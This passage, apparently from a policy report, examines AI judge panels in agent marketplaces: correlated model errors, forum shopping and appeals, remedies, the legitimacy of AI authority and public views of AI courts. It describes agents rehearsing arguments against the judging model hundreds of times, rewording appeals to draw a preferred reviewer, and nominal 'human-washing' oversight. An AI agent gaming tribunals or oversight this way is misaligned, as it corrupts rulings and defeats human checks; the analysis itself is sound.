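independent judges. The ten were worth about 3.5, even when they agreed unanimously. Similarly, *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) found that nine judges from seven model families were worth between 2.0 and 2.5 on a language-comprehension task.

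By the same formula, at a correlation of 0.21, a panel of any size is worth at most about five independent judges. The Internet Court's starting panel of five would be worth 2.7, and the 1,280 validators it could reach after eight appeals would be worth 4.8. The real correlation among its validators depends on which models they run, and would probably be higher if many used the same one. Using a variety of models helps somewhat. In *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, two judges that differed only in the random seed used for training had error correlations of 0.36 to 0.39, compared with an average of 0.24 between different models.

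Similar results appear on legal questions. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), the models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong answer 87% of the time on average. A majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3% of questions, while the best single model was right on 90.5%. Part of that gap may reflect weaker models outvoting the best one, but at least one model was right on 98.4% of questions, and voting often failed to select that answer.

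The 119 contracts are the clearest example of shared errors. All six models missed the hidden clause in five of them. Six models that were each right 87% of the time and erred independently would all miss a given contract about once in 200,000 times. The average correlation between the models' errors was 0.54, which makes the six equivalent to only 1.6 independent judges. A model-assisted check classified each of the five clauses as reversing a standard market or legal term. One let a company sublicense its rights to anyone without the owner's consent. The models answered as if the contract contained the usual term.

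Still, the models' agreement was informative. All six chose the right answer on 87 contracts and the same wrong answer on two, so their unanimous verdicts were right about 98% of the time. An institution can reasonably rely on a unanimous AI panel for ordinary terms. But it should not treat a second unanimous panel as much confirmation of the first, particularly when the contract is unusual, because anything that misled the first panel would probably mislead the second.

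### Whether a human reviewer is independent

A human might catch these shared errors because people learn and reason differently from AI models. Arbel and Hoffman's experiment provides some direct evidence of this. One contract required a beverage company to pay for bottles made to its forecast, and a follow-up question was about the price. The hidden clause allowed either of two prices. Models correctly answered that the company must pay in 84 runs, but gave the wrong price in all of them. In nearly all of these runs, they chose the price stated prominently elsewhere in the contract. The human participants did much better on this question.

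On the main question about the same contract, however, the lawyers did worse than ordinary people. Most of the lawyers who erred assumed that the company had to pay only for signed orders, a common arrangement that these parties had not chosen. Legal experience seems to have misled them much as training data misled the models. A marketplace that hired lawyers to check unusual contracts could therefore get reviewers who share one of the panel's main weaknesses. The lawyers would do better if they asked the parties why they had chosen the unusual term.

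Humans can also notice that a question has more than one reasonable answer. In *A Two-Phase Stability Study of LLM Judges and Bar Council Examiners* (Akarajaradwong, Lertprasertphakorn and colleagues, 2026), three trained examiners and 26 AI judges marked the same 15 answers from a mock Thai bar exam. Humans and models largely agreed where the marking rules were clear. The rules did not specify how to mark an answer that reached the correct conclusion but left out a decisive legal provision. Two examiners gave such answers 6 to 8 points out of 10, and the third gave them 1 or 2. Twenty-two of the models gave scores in or near the higher range, and none consistently marked as strictly as the third examiner.

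This involved only three examiners and five disputed answers, but it illustrates a drawback of relying on AI agreement. The panel of models looked more reliable than the humans, but the humans' disagreement revealed a gap in the rules. If reviewers in a marketplace disagreed about a late delivery, that might likewise be a reason to rewrite the rule. Until then, sellers would still get different rulings, and some would try to exploit that.

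Reviewers who read the AI's ruling first lose much of their independence, as the radiologists described earlier did, and judges may too. *Law is vulnerable to AI influence; interface design can help* (Nielsen, Swoopes and Glassman) cites a sentencing experiment in which an arbitrary number influenced participants, including judges, at least as much as precedent did. The paper also describes judges in a Chinese court who decided a case and then asked an AI model to write a justification. A model used this way is no independent check on the judge, because it supports whatever she has already decided.

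A reviewer's independence also doesn't make up for lower accuracy. Suppose a panel is right in 88% of disputes that have two possible outcomes, and an independent reviewer is right in 80%. If her view always prevails, accuracy falls to 80%. But her disagreement still helps identify the panel's errors, because the panel is wrong in about 35% of the cases where she disagrees with it and only 3% of those where she agrees. If she were right only 59% of the time, like the lawyers reading contracts, those figures would be 16% and 9%, so her disagreement would be much weaker evidence of an error.

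The marketplace could therefore send disagreements to a second human, as in the procedure Berger and colleagues tested, and let that person question the parties and obtain new evidence. With the more accurate reviewer, 27 of every 100 disputes would go to a hearing. If the hearings reached the right result 90% of the time, overall accuracy would rise to about 95%, and a human would still make the final decision in those cases.

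## Forum shopping and strategic appeals

Forum shopping means choosing where to bring or reopen a dispute based on who is likely to win there. Parties have a reason to do this when reviewers rule differently. If one human reviewer usually halves refunds for late delivery and another usually upholds them in full, sellers will try to reach the first and buyers the second.

People also choose forums for legitimate reasons. Two firms may agree on an arbitrator because she understands software or charges less. A seller who appeals because the panel misread a timestamp is using the appeal properly, even though she also hopes to win. An institution usually can't tell legitimate motives from strategic ones, and the same appeal may involve both a real error and a hand-picked reviewer. For lawyers, forum shopping is not clearly misconduct. *Why Do Judges Compete for Cases?* (Gugliuzza and Anderson,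 2025) cites the view that failing to choose an advantageous court may be malpractice. An agent told to get the best result for its principal would shop for the same reason.

Courts can also try to attract cases, a practice Klerman and Reilly (2016) call "forum selling" in their paper of that name. They think it may be beneficial when both sides choose the forum together, as in a contract between experienced firms, because neither side would agree to a forum biased against it. New York, for instance, attracts contract cases by offering expert judges and efficient case management. When the claimant alone chooses, courts that want more cases have to please claimants, to the other side's disadvantage.

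### The patent judge in Waco

Patent owners filed five suits in Waco, Texas, in the two years before Alan Albright became a federal judge there in 2018. They filed more than 2,000 in his first three years, by Gugliuzza and Anderson's count. Albright received 23% of all new US patent suits in 2021, according to the law firm Goodwin (2022).

Albright was the only judge in Waco, so anyone who filed there was certain to get him. He had been a patent litigator, and he used conferences and bar events to invite patent owners to file in his court. He also set fast schedules, rarely transferred cases and was reluctant to end them early.

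Judge Albright doesn't seem to have guaranteed patent owners a win, since they won 11 of his 21 jury trials up to May 2023. Gugliuzza and Anderson think procedure mattered more, because most patent cases settle and a defendant facing a fast, expensive trial will pay more to avoid it. A former clerk of his rejected the criticism, telling Bloomberg Law in *Judge Albright's Exit to Reverberate Among Texas Patent Cases* (2026) that being "fair, fast, and efficient" had made the judge a target for defence lawyers.

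A marketplace that compared only the win rates of its tribunals could miss this kind of shopping. Suppose two tribunals find for buyers equally often, but one freezes the seller's account as soon as a buyer complains. Buyers with weak claims would prefer that one, since the seller may offer them money just to resume selling.

### When an appeal is worth making

A party who cares only about money should appeal when the chance of reversal, *p*, times the amount at stake, *S*, exceeds the cost of appealing, *c*:

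*pS* > *c*.

An appeal with $200 at stake and a 5% chance of reversal is worth $10 on average, so it makes sense to file if it costs $1 but not if it costs $50. Lowering the cost from $50 to $1 reduces the chance of success needed to break even from 25% to 0.5%.

A losing party deciding whether to appeal has little reason to consider what the appeal costs everyone else. Shavell (2010), in *On the Design of the Appeals Process*, gives an example in which a reversal is worth $250,000 both to the appellant and to society. The appeal costs the appellant $40,000, the other side $30,000 and the court $30,000. The appellant gains on average from appealing whenever the chance of reversal exceeds 16%, but society gains only above 40%. Appeals between those two thresholds waste money on average. Parties can also appeal too rarely, since a reversal may clarify a rule for thousands of later traders,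 and the appellant has no reason to count their benefit.

Some appeals are profitable even with no chance of success. If the loser keeps the disputed $200 while the appeal is pending, a three-week delay earns him $1.15 at 10% annual interest, more than the $1 cost of the appeal. Holding the money in escrow removes this motive. A large seller may also have a stake in later cases. If the ruling will govern 500 similar disputes, a 5% chance of reversing it is worth $5,000 rather than the $10 it would be worth in a single case, and the seller can wait for a case with sympathetic facts before appealing.

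Often only the winner of a dispute has something to lose from further argument. *The Economics of Appeals* (Hylton and Kim, 2026) presents a model of this kind, in which plaintiffs tend to be reluctant to appeal and civil defendants inclined to. The parties' beliefs about their chances matter a great deal in the model. If losers are pessimistic enough, few appeal and the higher court corrects little.

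### What changes when agents do the filing

An appeals system works partly because filing takes effort. *The Appeals Process as a Means of Error Correction* (Shavell, 1995) argues that appeals let society use what losing parties know about mistakes at low cost, because the higher tribunal hears only some of the cases. When an agent can draft an appeal for pennies, a loser who knows the ruling was right may appeal anyway. If losers appealed every ruling in the earlier break-even example, instead of only a tenth of the correct ones, the $707 gain from reviewing appeals would become a $1,260 loss.

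Agents can also study the reviewers. Suppose one human reviewer reverses 5% of similar rulings and another reverses 25%. In a $200 dispute, an appeal to the first is worth $10 on average and an appeal to the second $50, so an appeal that costs $20 is worth filing only if the agent can reach the second. Better prediction also discourages hopeless appeals, because an agent that correctly puts its chances at 0.1% will not spend even $1 on one.

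Filing appeals in bulk can be profitable even when each one is unlikely to succeed. A firm that files 1,000 such appeals at $1 each, with a 5% chance on each, spends $1,000 and expects to win $10,000. A human reviewer who needs five minutes per appeal would spend 83 hours on them, and about 950 would fail. Some targets would also pay to avoid the process. If answering a baseless complaint takes $15 worth of a seller's time, she saves money by settling it for $10. If her agent can answer it for ten cents, she has no reason to settle, so bulk filing does the most harm where a person has to respond.

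Other appellants would suffer as well. *Forum Crowding* (Narechania, Kisch and Scoville, 2024) describes a study by Bert Huang of US appeals courts that received a sudden influx of cases from government agencies. Their judges became more likely to uphold lower courts' decisions in unrelated cases. A flood of weak appeals in a marketplace might similarly lead tired reviewers to approve rulings they would otherwise have corrected.

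Some evidence suggests that AI has increased filings in human courts, though it covers new lawsuits, not appeals. Cohen-Sasson (2026), in *The New Pro Se*, examined about 2.8 million US federal civil filings and found that the share brought by people without lawyers rose from 11.33% before ChatGPT's release to 16.94% after it. Shah and Levy (2026), in *Access to Justice in the Age of AI*, found a similar rise, concentrated in case types that rely on formulaic documents. Neither comparison proves that AI caused the increase. Georgetown Law's *A Response to Access to Justice in the Age of AI* objects that Shah and Levy relied on AI-detection software, a doubtful method, and treated people as a burden for using the one kind of help they can afford.

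Cohen-Sasson also used writing style to flag complaints that AI had probably helped to draft. These cited more law than the others but were no more likely to win, and courts dismissed 61.1% of them, compared with 53.6% of the rest. Lawyers for businesses complain of opportunists. In *When AI-Generated Letters, Complaints, and Claims Become Litigation Pressure*, Mohamed and Curran (2026) warn of polished, high-volume demands that are expensive to answer even when baseless. But the flagged complaints came disproportionately from people filing for the first time in Cohen-Sasson's sample, which doesn't fit the idea that a few serial litigants are responsible. Cheap drafting probably brings in honest people with weak cases as well as opportunists, and any remedy that makes filing expensive will stop both.

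### Openings that a human layer creates

Adding humans above an AI panel gives the parties one more tribunal to choose or avoid. Suppose a dispute is so close that the panel and the human would each find for the seller half the time, independently. If the loser always appeals, the human's ruling decides every case and each side still wins half. But if only the seller can afford to appeal, she wins 75% of the time, because she needs to succeed only once. Her advantage comes from unequal access to the human, and it would be the same if the second tribunal were another AI.

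Rules that divide cases between humans and AI give people a reason to disguise their cases. The September 2026 version of *ADRP*, a draft dispute protocol by Stone (2026), sends disputes over transactions of up to $1,000 to an AI panel and larger ones to humans. A seller who prefers the AI panel could split a $1,500 order into two of $750. *ADRP* also sends claims that software can settle, such as an invalid signature, to software, and claims about whether the work was good enough to arbitrators. Stone expects adversaries to mislabel claims to get the route they want, and requires the software to check each label against the evidence.

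Owners in different countries can also turn to different courts, each of which may consider itself the final authority. RPX's *Judge Gilstrap Was Still on Top in 2025* (2026) reports that the European Union's highest court expanded the power of European courts to decide patent claims from outside the EU in early 2025. An American company, Onesta, then sued BMW in Munich over US patents, apparently the first such case in a German court. BMW went to Albright, who ordered Onesta to end the German suit. The US patent appeals court first refused to suspend his order and then temporarily blocked it. A buyer in Texas and a seller in Munich could fight over an agent's contract in the same way and spend far more than the contract was worth. Stone leaves cross-border disputes out of ADRP's first version.

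Parties to a dispute can also lobby a human who holds a veto. Samsung, a frequent defendant in the patent court in Marshall, Texas, built an ice rink across the street from the courthouse, which Gugliuzza and Anderson cite as an attempt to win over potential jurors. They also list reasons a judge might seek cases, including fame, business for the local economy and a well-paid career after leaving the bench. No comparable record exists for agent institutions, but parties would have a financial incentive to lobby. If a seller has 5,000 disputes a year at $200 each, persuading the veto holder to favour sellers in one more case in every hundred is worth $10,000 a year. The seller could do this by subtler means than bribery, and the deposits that AgentCity requires would not guard against a reviewer who hopes for a job with the seller.

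### Whether human authority is the cause

Parties could shop for a forum just as easily if no human were involved. The Internet Court's standard already lists several dispute services, and different AI models can favour different sides of a contract. A company that sells AI rulings may also have a stronger motive to attract claimants than a judge on a fixed salary. Gandall, Kieffaber and McLaren (2025), in *We Built Judge.ai. And You Should Buy It*, advertise an AI arbitrator for a flat $10,000, compared with $100,000 for a conventional arbitration, and predict that private AI tribunals will gradually outcompete public courts. Competition may improve the service for both buyers and sellers if they choose it together, but if every buyer can choose it after a dispute has begun, the service that refunds buyers most readily will get the business.

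AI tribunals may be easier to exploit than human reviewers in one respect. An agent that knows which model will judge a case can run that model privately on 500 versions of its argument and submit the one that wins most often. It can't rehearse this way with a human reviewer, so it has to rely on her past rulings. If she has reversed 10 of 40, her 25% reversal rate has a margin of error of about 13 percentage points. Letting her review the AI's ruling could make this kind of rehearsal less valuable.

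A single human court at the top can also reduce the differences between forums that make shopping worthwhile. In 1982, the US Congress created the Federal Circuit to hear patent appeals from the whole country, which made patent law more uniform. Lawyers then began to look for trial courts with favourable procedures, which drew them to Texas. The Federal Circuit eventually intervened there. Between October 2020 and the end of 2022, it overturned more than 20 of Albright's refusals to transfer a case, while all the other federal appeals courts combined granted one request to overturn a decision about venue. But it had to intervene one case at a time, and most parties settle before an appeals court can help them.

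The problem in Waco arose because one side could choose the judge and be certain of getting him. Human authority creates the same problem when reviewers apply different standards and a party can choose among them. A single human body whose rulings bind every panel below it would probably reduce forum shopping, provided its rulings cover procedure as well as outcomes.

### Remedies and the claimants they exclude

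The most direct remedy is to fix the forum before anyone knows what the dispute will be. Under ADRP, an owner names the pool of arbitrators when deploying an agent, and a later change doesn't affect deals already under way. This stops a party from moving to a friendlier tribunal after things go wrong. Fixing the forum in advance is fair to the extent that both sides really chose it. Klerman and Reilly doubt the benefit where one party is unsophisticated. They cite the system for internet domain name disputes as a bad arrangement, because everyone who registers a name must accept it, but the trademark owner who complains picks the arbitration provider. A small seller who must accept a marketplace's chosen tribunal to trade there could be in a similar position.

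Fees discourage weak appeals by making them more expensive. Shavell's ideal fee equals what the appeal costs the other side and the court. In his example, it would raise the minimum chance of success that makes an appeal worthwhile from 16% to the right level of 40%. He acknowledges that authorities may lack the information to set this fee. ADRP charges 10% of the transaction to file a dispute, with a minimum of $1, and one and a half times as much to appeal. On a $200 deal, the appeal fee is $30, which is refunded if the appeal succeeds. An appeal then pays only if its chance of success exceeds about 13%, so the appeal with a 5% chance is no longer worth making.

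That fee would also stop an honest trader who has a 10% chance of winning because her evidence is poor, or who doesn't have $30. The minimum fee is proportionally higher for small purchases, since appealing a ruling about a $3 purchase would cost $1.50. Even a claimant who is mostly right may lose part of the fee. In Stone's example, an agent books a $250 hotel room in the wrong Portland because its instructions didn't name the state, and the buyer recovers $175 but forfeits half of the $25 filing fee.

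Stone recognises that fees do little to deter a rich party who is willing to pay them to harass someone. One of his answers is to cap each owner's filings at 0.5% of their transactions over the past 30 days, so a firm with 10,000 transactions could file 50 disputes. Taken literally, the cap would stop an owner with fewer than 200 transactions from filing any, so it would need an exception for people who trade rarely.

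Random assignment excludes almost nobody, but it is easy to undermine. In July 2022, Albright's district began assigning Waco's patent cases at random among 12 judges, so he should have received about 8% of them. Goodwin (2023) found that he got nearly half over the first seven months. Gugliuzza and Anderson explain that many new cases went to him because they were related to ones he already had. The district's monthly patent filings fell only from 82 to 64, according to Bloomberg Law's *The West Texas Exodus in Patent Law Didn’t Materialize*.

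The change had more effect over a longer period. Albright received just over 130 patent cases in the year to April 2026, when he confirmed that he would step down. But patent owners had found other judges. RPX reports that Rodney Gilstrap, who sits in the Eastern District of Texas, handled 19% of new US patent suits in 2025. After a 2017 Supreme Court ruling restricted where patent owners could sue, that district's share fell from more than 40% to 10%, but Finnegan's *East Texas Reclaims Its Patent Crown* (2026) reports that it is again the busiest patent court in the country. Random assignment in one court won't stop forum shopping if claimants can file in another.

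An agent marketplace could assign appeals at random across its whole pool of reviewers, but its agents would look for weaknesses in the draw. If the result depended only on the text of the appeal, an agent could reword it thousands of times until it drew the reviewer it wanted. The ADRP draft prevents this by using a function that depends on a secret key and whose result anyone can check afterwards. It also refunds 75% of the fee to a party who withdraws before the evidence stage, even after the arbitrators are known, but it treats the withdrawn dispute as closed. If a marketplace allowed refiling, a party to a $200 deal could redraw the arbitrators for $5 each time. Random assignment also doesn't make reviewers more alike, so an honest claimant can still lose because she drew a strict one, and she can't ask for a specialist.

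The last remedy is to require permission to appeal, which means the reviewer takes a quick look before a full hearing. In Shavell's example, the quick look costs $20,000 and a full appeal costs $100,000. The quick look reveals whether the chance of reversal is 10% or 90%, and only the 90% cases go on. The table shows the average net benefit to society.

| Initial chance of reversal | Full appeal at once | Permission first | Best choice |
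|---|---|---|---|
| 15% | −$62,500 | −$12,188 | No appeal |
| 30% | −$25,000 | $11,250 | Permission first |
| 50% | $25,000 | $42,500 | Permission first |
| 80% | $100,000 | $89,375 | Full appeal |

Permission can therefore widen access as well as restrict it. In this example, a claimant with a 30% chance should not get a full appeal, but the court should still check whether hers is one of the strong cases. Shavell proposes letting people choose, at the first level of appeal, between appealing directly and asking permission first. He notes that about three quarters of US appeals fail, and expects that many of those appellants would ask permission, the cheaper route.

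The example assumes that a quick look reliably separates good appeals from bad ones. A reviewer who wants to save time may refuse too many, and those she wrongly refuses will be the ones that take longest to understand. An AI model could screen appeals cheaply, but a model that shares the panel's blind spots would tend to refuse appeals in cases the panel got wrong. The marketplace could have a human hear a random sample of the refused appeals in full, and loosen the screening if many of them succeed.

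## Legitimacy: who has the right to decide

A trader who can't afford the appeal fee, or whom a screener turns away, stays bound by a ruling she thinks is wrong. Whoever set the fee and the screening rules needed the right to do so. Legitimacy is a body's right to make binding decisions, and perceived legitimacy is people's belief that it has that right. People may wrongly believe that a fraudster posing as an arbitrator has the right, or stop believing that a court has it after the court acquits a hated defendant, even if it still does. Surveys can measure only the belief, so defending a body's right to decide takes an argument.

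### The argument in four steps

The main argument for a human last word runs as follows:

1. A decision that binds people must be justifiable to them.
2. It is justifiable to them only if they, or humans answerable to them, can write it or contest it.
3. AI agents on their own cannot meet that condition.
4. Humans must therefore keep the last word.

Two invented cases support opposite answers. In the first, two software firms agree that an AI panel will settle any dispute over a $20,000 data contract, with no appeal to a human. Both firms have lawyers and could have chosen an ordinary arbitrator. In the second, most landlords in a town let AI agents manage their flats, and the agents adopt a rule that raises rents on renewal whenever few flats are empty. The rule raises one tenant's rent from $1,500 to $1,600 a month. She has no agent in the system and has never heard of the rule.

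### Whether people are owed a justification

The first premise rests on respect for the person who has to obey. *Having Your Day in Robot Court* (Chen, Stremitzer and Tobia, 2022) draws on two legal philosophers, Lon Fuller and Jeremy Waldron. Fuller thought adjudication was distinctive because the affected party takes part by presenting proofs and reasoned arguments. Waldron holds that law respects people by treating them as having their own view of how a rule applies to them. A seller whose buyer's server was down has such a view, and a panel that never hears it denies her that respect even if it reaches the right result.

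Joseph Raz, another legal philosopher, has an account of authority that doesn't need this premise. On his "service conception", an authority is legitimate over someone if she would act better on the reasons she already has by following its directives than by deciding for herself. She doesn't have to understand the authority's reasoning. Suppose the two firms both want to pay what they owe, and their own negotiators would get the amount right in 60% of disputes, while the panel gets it right in 88%. The firms would then do better to obey the panel.

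A human can also lose authority under the same test. Most of the bail judges described earlier predicted less accurately than the algorithm when they overruled it. On Raz's account, and considering only accuracy, those judges' overrides have a weaker claim to obedience than the algorithm's recommendations.

Raz limits the account to matters where deciding correctly is more important than deciding for oneself. Nobody should marry on a matchmaker's orders, for example, however good the matchmaker's record. The firms can let others decide whether a dataset arrived on time. But how to balance the interests of a town's tenants and landlords seems much more like something its residents should decide themselves, even if they decide badly.

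People also need a way to tell whether the authority is any good. Rost (2026) points out in *Cognitive Comparability and the Limits of Governance* that Raz's service conception relies on people being able to judge an authority's track record. The Internet Court has no public record of rulings, so for now a firm that accepts its decisions does so on grounds other than the service conception.

The rent rule fails Raz's test more directly. The landlords' agents may predict the housing market very well, but they use that skill to act on the landlords' reasons, not the tenant's. Rost also cites the philosopher David Estlund, who uses the term "expert/boss fallacy" for the mistake of inferring that someone who knows more has the right to rule. The agents' expertise might be a good reason for the tenant to ask them for a forecast, but it gives them no authority over her.

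### Who must be able to write or contest the decision

The strongest support for the second premise comes from democratic theory. Thomas Christiano argues that institutions must treat people as equals in ways those people can recognise. Waldron argues that the fair way to settle citizens' disagreements about their rights is to give each citizen an equal say. The rent rule fails both tests, because the landlords' agents took part in making it and the tenant did not. AgentCity's voting rule would not help her, because a person without an agent has no vote.

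However, equal say doesn't support every form of final human authority. In *The Core of the Case Against Judicial Review* (2006), Waldron objects to letting judges strike down laws in countries with well-functioning legislatures, because a majority of a few unelected judges then outvotes everyone else. The same objection applies to a human panel that a platform appoints. Five adjudicators whom the tenant cannot vote for, petition or remove give her no more say than five AI models would. In the second premise, "answerable to them" therefore matters at least as much as "humans".

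The philosopher Philip Pettit's republican theory starts from power rather than votes. He defines people as free when no one has the power to interfere with them arbitrarily, whether or not anyone uses it. Even if the agents' rule had lowered the tenant's rent, she would still have been living under a power she could not check. This explains why a right of appeal can be valuable to people who never use it, but not why the check must be the power to make the final decision. A regulator who could suspend the rule, or a tenants' association that could force the agents to reconsider it, would also reduce the agents' power over her.

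The landlords could object that their rule binds only their own agents, and that nobody owes customers a vote on prices, even though prices affect them. This is a fair answer from one landlord in a competitive market, because a tenant can refuse the price and rent from someone else. It is much weaker when a rule covers most of the flats in town, because the landlords' agreement takes away those alternatives.

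Theories based on consent most clearly justify the two firms' choice. People have long accepted private arbitrators because both sides chose them, and the firms chose their panel knowingly. Their choice also satisfies the second premise, since humans wrote the terms under which the panel decides. Requiring a human to have the final say on each ruling would override a choice that both firms were entitled to make.

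But the firms' consent covers only the panel they agreed to, so it might not hold if the operator quietly replaced the models with worse ones. The firms also cannot consent for anyone else. If the panel ordered one firm to hand over its customers' personal records, those customers could object that they had never accepted the panel's authority. The argument from consent is weakest for the tenant, who agreed to a lease but not to a system in which her landlord and his competitors set rents together.

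### Whether AI agents can satisfy the condition alone

One defence of the third premise is that an AI model cannot justify anything, however accurate it becomes. Ebrahimi Afrouzi (2024), in *John Robots, Thurgood Martian, and the Syntax Monster*, imagines two creatures that can each predict every word a human judge would write. The Martian does it by tracking physical particles, and the syntax monster by tracking patterns in earlier texts. Suppose each rules that Tom should pay Chris ten shillings, and Tom asks why. The Martian can cite only facts about particles, and the monster only facts about patterns. Tom wanted to know what made the payment right, and neither answer addresses that. Ebrahimi Afrouzi argues that AI judges share this defect, because they too work from correlations.

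A human judge's ruling also has physical causes. Ebrahimi Afrouzi accepts this, but replies that the judge can also offer reasons of the right kind, whereas the monster, as he defines it, can offer only causes. The argument therefore depends on whether a real AI model resembles the monster. Today's models can write that Tom should pay because he broke a promise, and can respond when Tom disputes it. Those reasons are only for show if they play no part in producing the ruling. But if changing them would change the ruling, it is harder to say what the model lacks that a judge has. Ebrahimi Afrouzi assumes an answer by treating correlation as inherent to the technology.

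Even if he is right, much of an agent tribunal's work might not be subject to the objection. He allows the monster to replace an economist, because a market forecast needs no moral justification. Whether a file arrived at 2:59 or 3:01 is also a question of fact, which a panel could settle by any reliable method before applying a rule that humans had justified. The objection is stronger when the panel must decide whether a seller deserves an exception.

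The philosopher John Danaher defends the third premise on different grounds. In *The Threat of Algocracy* (2016), he accepts that algorithms may improve public decisions but worries that people will be unable to follow how those decisions are made or take part in making them. He models the argument on Estlund's objection to rule by experts. He doubts that resisting such systems, or accommodating them by finding ways for people to keep up, will succeed without sacrificing other things people value. His concern applies to the tenant, who would struggle to contest the rule even if she had the right, because she does not know that it exists, what data it uses or how it produced her $100 increase.

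Some of that ignorance is easy to fix. Rost separates opacity, where people lack access to a system's reasoning or the tools to interpret it, from incomprehensibility, where humans could not follow the reasoning even with full access. His example is COMPAS, a simple statistical model that scores criminal defendants' risk of reoffending. Defendants could not inspect it because its developer claimed trade secrecy. In *State v. Loomis* (2016), Wisconsin's highest court let judges consult its scores if they were warned about its limits. The landlords' rule is also simple enough that they could publish it in a paragraph any tenant would understand.

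Incomprehensibility is the harder problem, and Rost thinks it exposes an assumption that theorists of government have never had to state. He calls this assumption cognitive comparability, a rough parity between the minds of those who govern and those they govern. Public justification requires citizens who can follow the reasons, Pettit's checks require people who can recognise an arbitrary act, and Raz's account requires people who can judge results. A diligent citizen could follow even a 200-page court opinion, because she and the judge think in broadly the same way. Nobody could follow the decisions of an authority whose advantage lay in reasoning that no human can perform.

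Rost tests the assumption on an imagined superintelligent authority with a limited mandate and a human override. Even assuming that it tries to carry out its mandate, he finds that it fails four of his six tests. Better design might fix two of the failures, the danger of relying on a single system and the pressure to keep widening its mandate as people see how well it performs. He thinks the other two, public justification and freedom from domination, would require new political theory.

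He also argues that checks on such an authority would fail together. A central bank can be secretive and still face questions from legislators, who can also replace its leaders. Both checks work because legislators can judge for themselves how the bank is doing. If overseers could no longer judge an institution's performance, they would not know what to ask it or when to replace it.

Rost acknowledges the objection that his result is circular because he judges a superior mind by theories that require citizens to understand it. He replies that existing institutions get mixed results on the same tests, so he has not rigged them. This shows that the tests distinguish between human-run institutions, but not that understanding is necessary for legitimacy, which a follower of Raz would dispute.

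The argument also applies to only some agent institutions. Rost considers a single system far beyond human ability, and notes that several systems checking each other might do better. A panel that rules on late deliveries may be faster and more accurate than people, but a trader can still understand what it decided and why that matters to her. If people could not understand a panel's reasoning, giving a human the last word would be the wrong remedy, because the reviewer could not tell when to overrule the panel. The comparability argument is therefore more useful for deciding which powers people should never delegate than for justifying a human appeal afterwards.

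### Human founders and a right to leave

Suppose humans write an institution's constitution and anyone may leave, but no human can overturn a ruling. This is probably enough to give the panel legitimate authority over the two firms. They chose it before any dispute arose, they could easily have gone elsewhere, and a bad ruling falls mainly on them. They might still want to pay for a human appeal in case the panel makes a serious mistake, but the panel's authority doesn't depend on having one.

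A right to leave protects people only if they can afford to leave. In *Of the Original Contract* (1748), David Hume mocked the idea that a poor peasant consents to his government by staying in the country. He compared the peasant to a man carried aboard a ship asleep, who can escape the captain's rule only by jumping into the sea. The tenant is in a similar but less desperate position. If moving would cost her $3,000 and she expects to stay two more years, a rent increase of $100 a month costs her $2,400, so she will pay it even if an identical flat is available at the old rent. Moving would save her money only if the increase exceeded $125 a month. Since the rule covers most of the town, there may be no flat at the old rent.

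The fact that humans founded the institution does not help her either, because the founders were landlords. Even for people who trust the founders, the original rules may settle very little. *Delegation Without Living Governance* (2026) argues that a chief executive who sets a strategy has only nominal authority if an AI system carries it out through thousands of small decisions that nobody reviews. If the founders told the agents to charge "a fair market rent", the agents decide every month what that means. The paper warns that people may live comfortably under systems they can neither understand nor influence.

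The argument for human authority holds for the tenant because she needs humans who answer to her to have the final say on the rule behind her rent increase. It does not support an appeal against the increase itself, since a reviewer who cancelled it would save her $1,200 a year but leave every other tenant paying. A town council could exercise that authority by limiting what landlords' agents may agree among themselves, without reviewing individual renewals. On this argument, humans should have final authority over rules that affect people outside the system, but consenting parties may do without it in their own disputes.

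Almeida, Filgueiras and Mendonça (2026) reach a compatible position from democratic theory in *Governing AI Agents with Democratic 'Algorithmic Institutions'*. They want humans to define and record the objectives of AI agents and to lead audits of what the agents did. They also warn against answering every problem with another layer of automated controllers, because each layer leaves people less room to act. The tenant could learn from recorded objectives whom to blame, but her rent would not change unless somebody with authority over the rule had to listen to her.

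### Whether people see AI judges as fair

Whether people believe an authority is legitimate matters in practice, even though it does not settle who has the right to rule. People are more likely to obey a decision they think is fair, and traders will avoid a tribunal they distrust. Chen, Stremitzer and Tobia ran two of the best-known experiments on how Americans judge AI courts. In September 2020 they gave 1,710 people a story about John, who wanted bail, a lighter sentence for manslaughter, or a refund for a $2,500 camera. John lost in every version, but the versions differed in whether a human or an algorithm decided, whether he had a hearing, and whether anyone could trace how much each factor counted. The story described both kinds of decision-maker as highly competent. Participants then rated, from 1 to 7, how far they agreed that the procedure was fair.

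On average, they rated the algorithm 0.47 points lower than the human. The study's regression results give these averages for each story:

| Story | Human decides | Algorithm decides | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Camera refund | 3.6 | 3.2 | 0.4 |
| Bail | 4.6 | 4.2 | 0.4 |
| Sentencing | 5.0 | 4.4 | 0.6 |

The differences between the three gaps are small enough to be due to chance. The refund story is the closest to an agent marketplace, and participants there rated even the human arbitrator below the midpoint of 4, so replacing an AI panel with a human would not have made that procedure popular.

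A larger experiment in March 2021, with 5,086 people and only the bail story, found a gap of 0.58. A hearing raised fairness ratings by 0.29 and a traceable decision raised them by 0.30, and neither effect differed detectably between human and AI judges. An AI court that offered both should therefore seem about as fair as a human court that offered neither, but less fair than a human court that offered both. In an exploratory analysis, the gap had more to do with beliefs about accuracy and thoroughness than with whether John could voice his arguments or the judge understood him. If that is right, a public record of accurate rulings might improve an AI tribunal's reputation more than a friendlier manner would.

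Both experiments took place before ChatGPT, but the gap has persisted. *Mitigating the judicial human–AI fairness gap* (Chen, Hermstrüwer and colleagues, 2026) reports two more experiments, with 7,651 participants and cases on sentencing, bail and arbitration. This time some participants read about a human judge who consulted an algorithm's recommendation but kept final authority, and for them the gap disappeared. In a talk of the same title, Hermstrüwer (2026) explained that the experiments also varied whether the judge's review was thorough or brief, and that a brief review was enough to close the gap.

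In Aghion and Tirole's terms, participants responded to the judge's formal authority and gave little weight to whether she had any real authority. This is worrying for anyone who treats public approval as a sign that oversight works. An institution could earn that approval by hiring someone to glance at each ruling, and people who would object to an AI court might accept its errors because a human had signed them. Chen, Hermstrüwer and colleagues call this risk "human-washing".

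Human review closed the gap completely for White and conservative participants but only partly for Black liberals. An earlier American study by Kim and Peng, summarised in *Perceptions of AI Across Sectors* (2025), found that participants generally preferred human judges, though racial and ethnic minorities were more approving of AI judges. Distrust of human judges among some people could explain both findings, since adding a human would reassure those people less, but neither study tests this.

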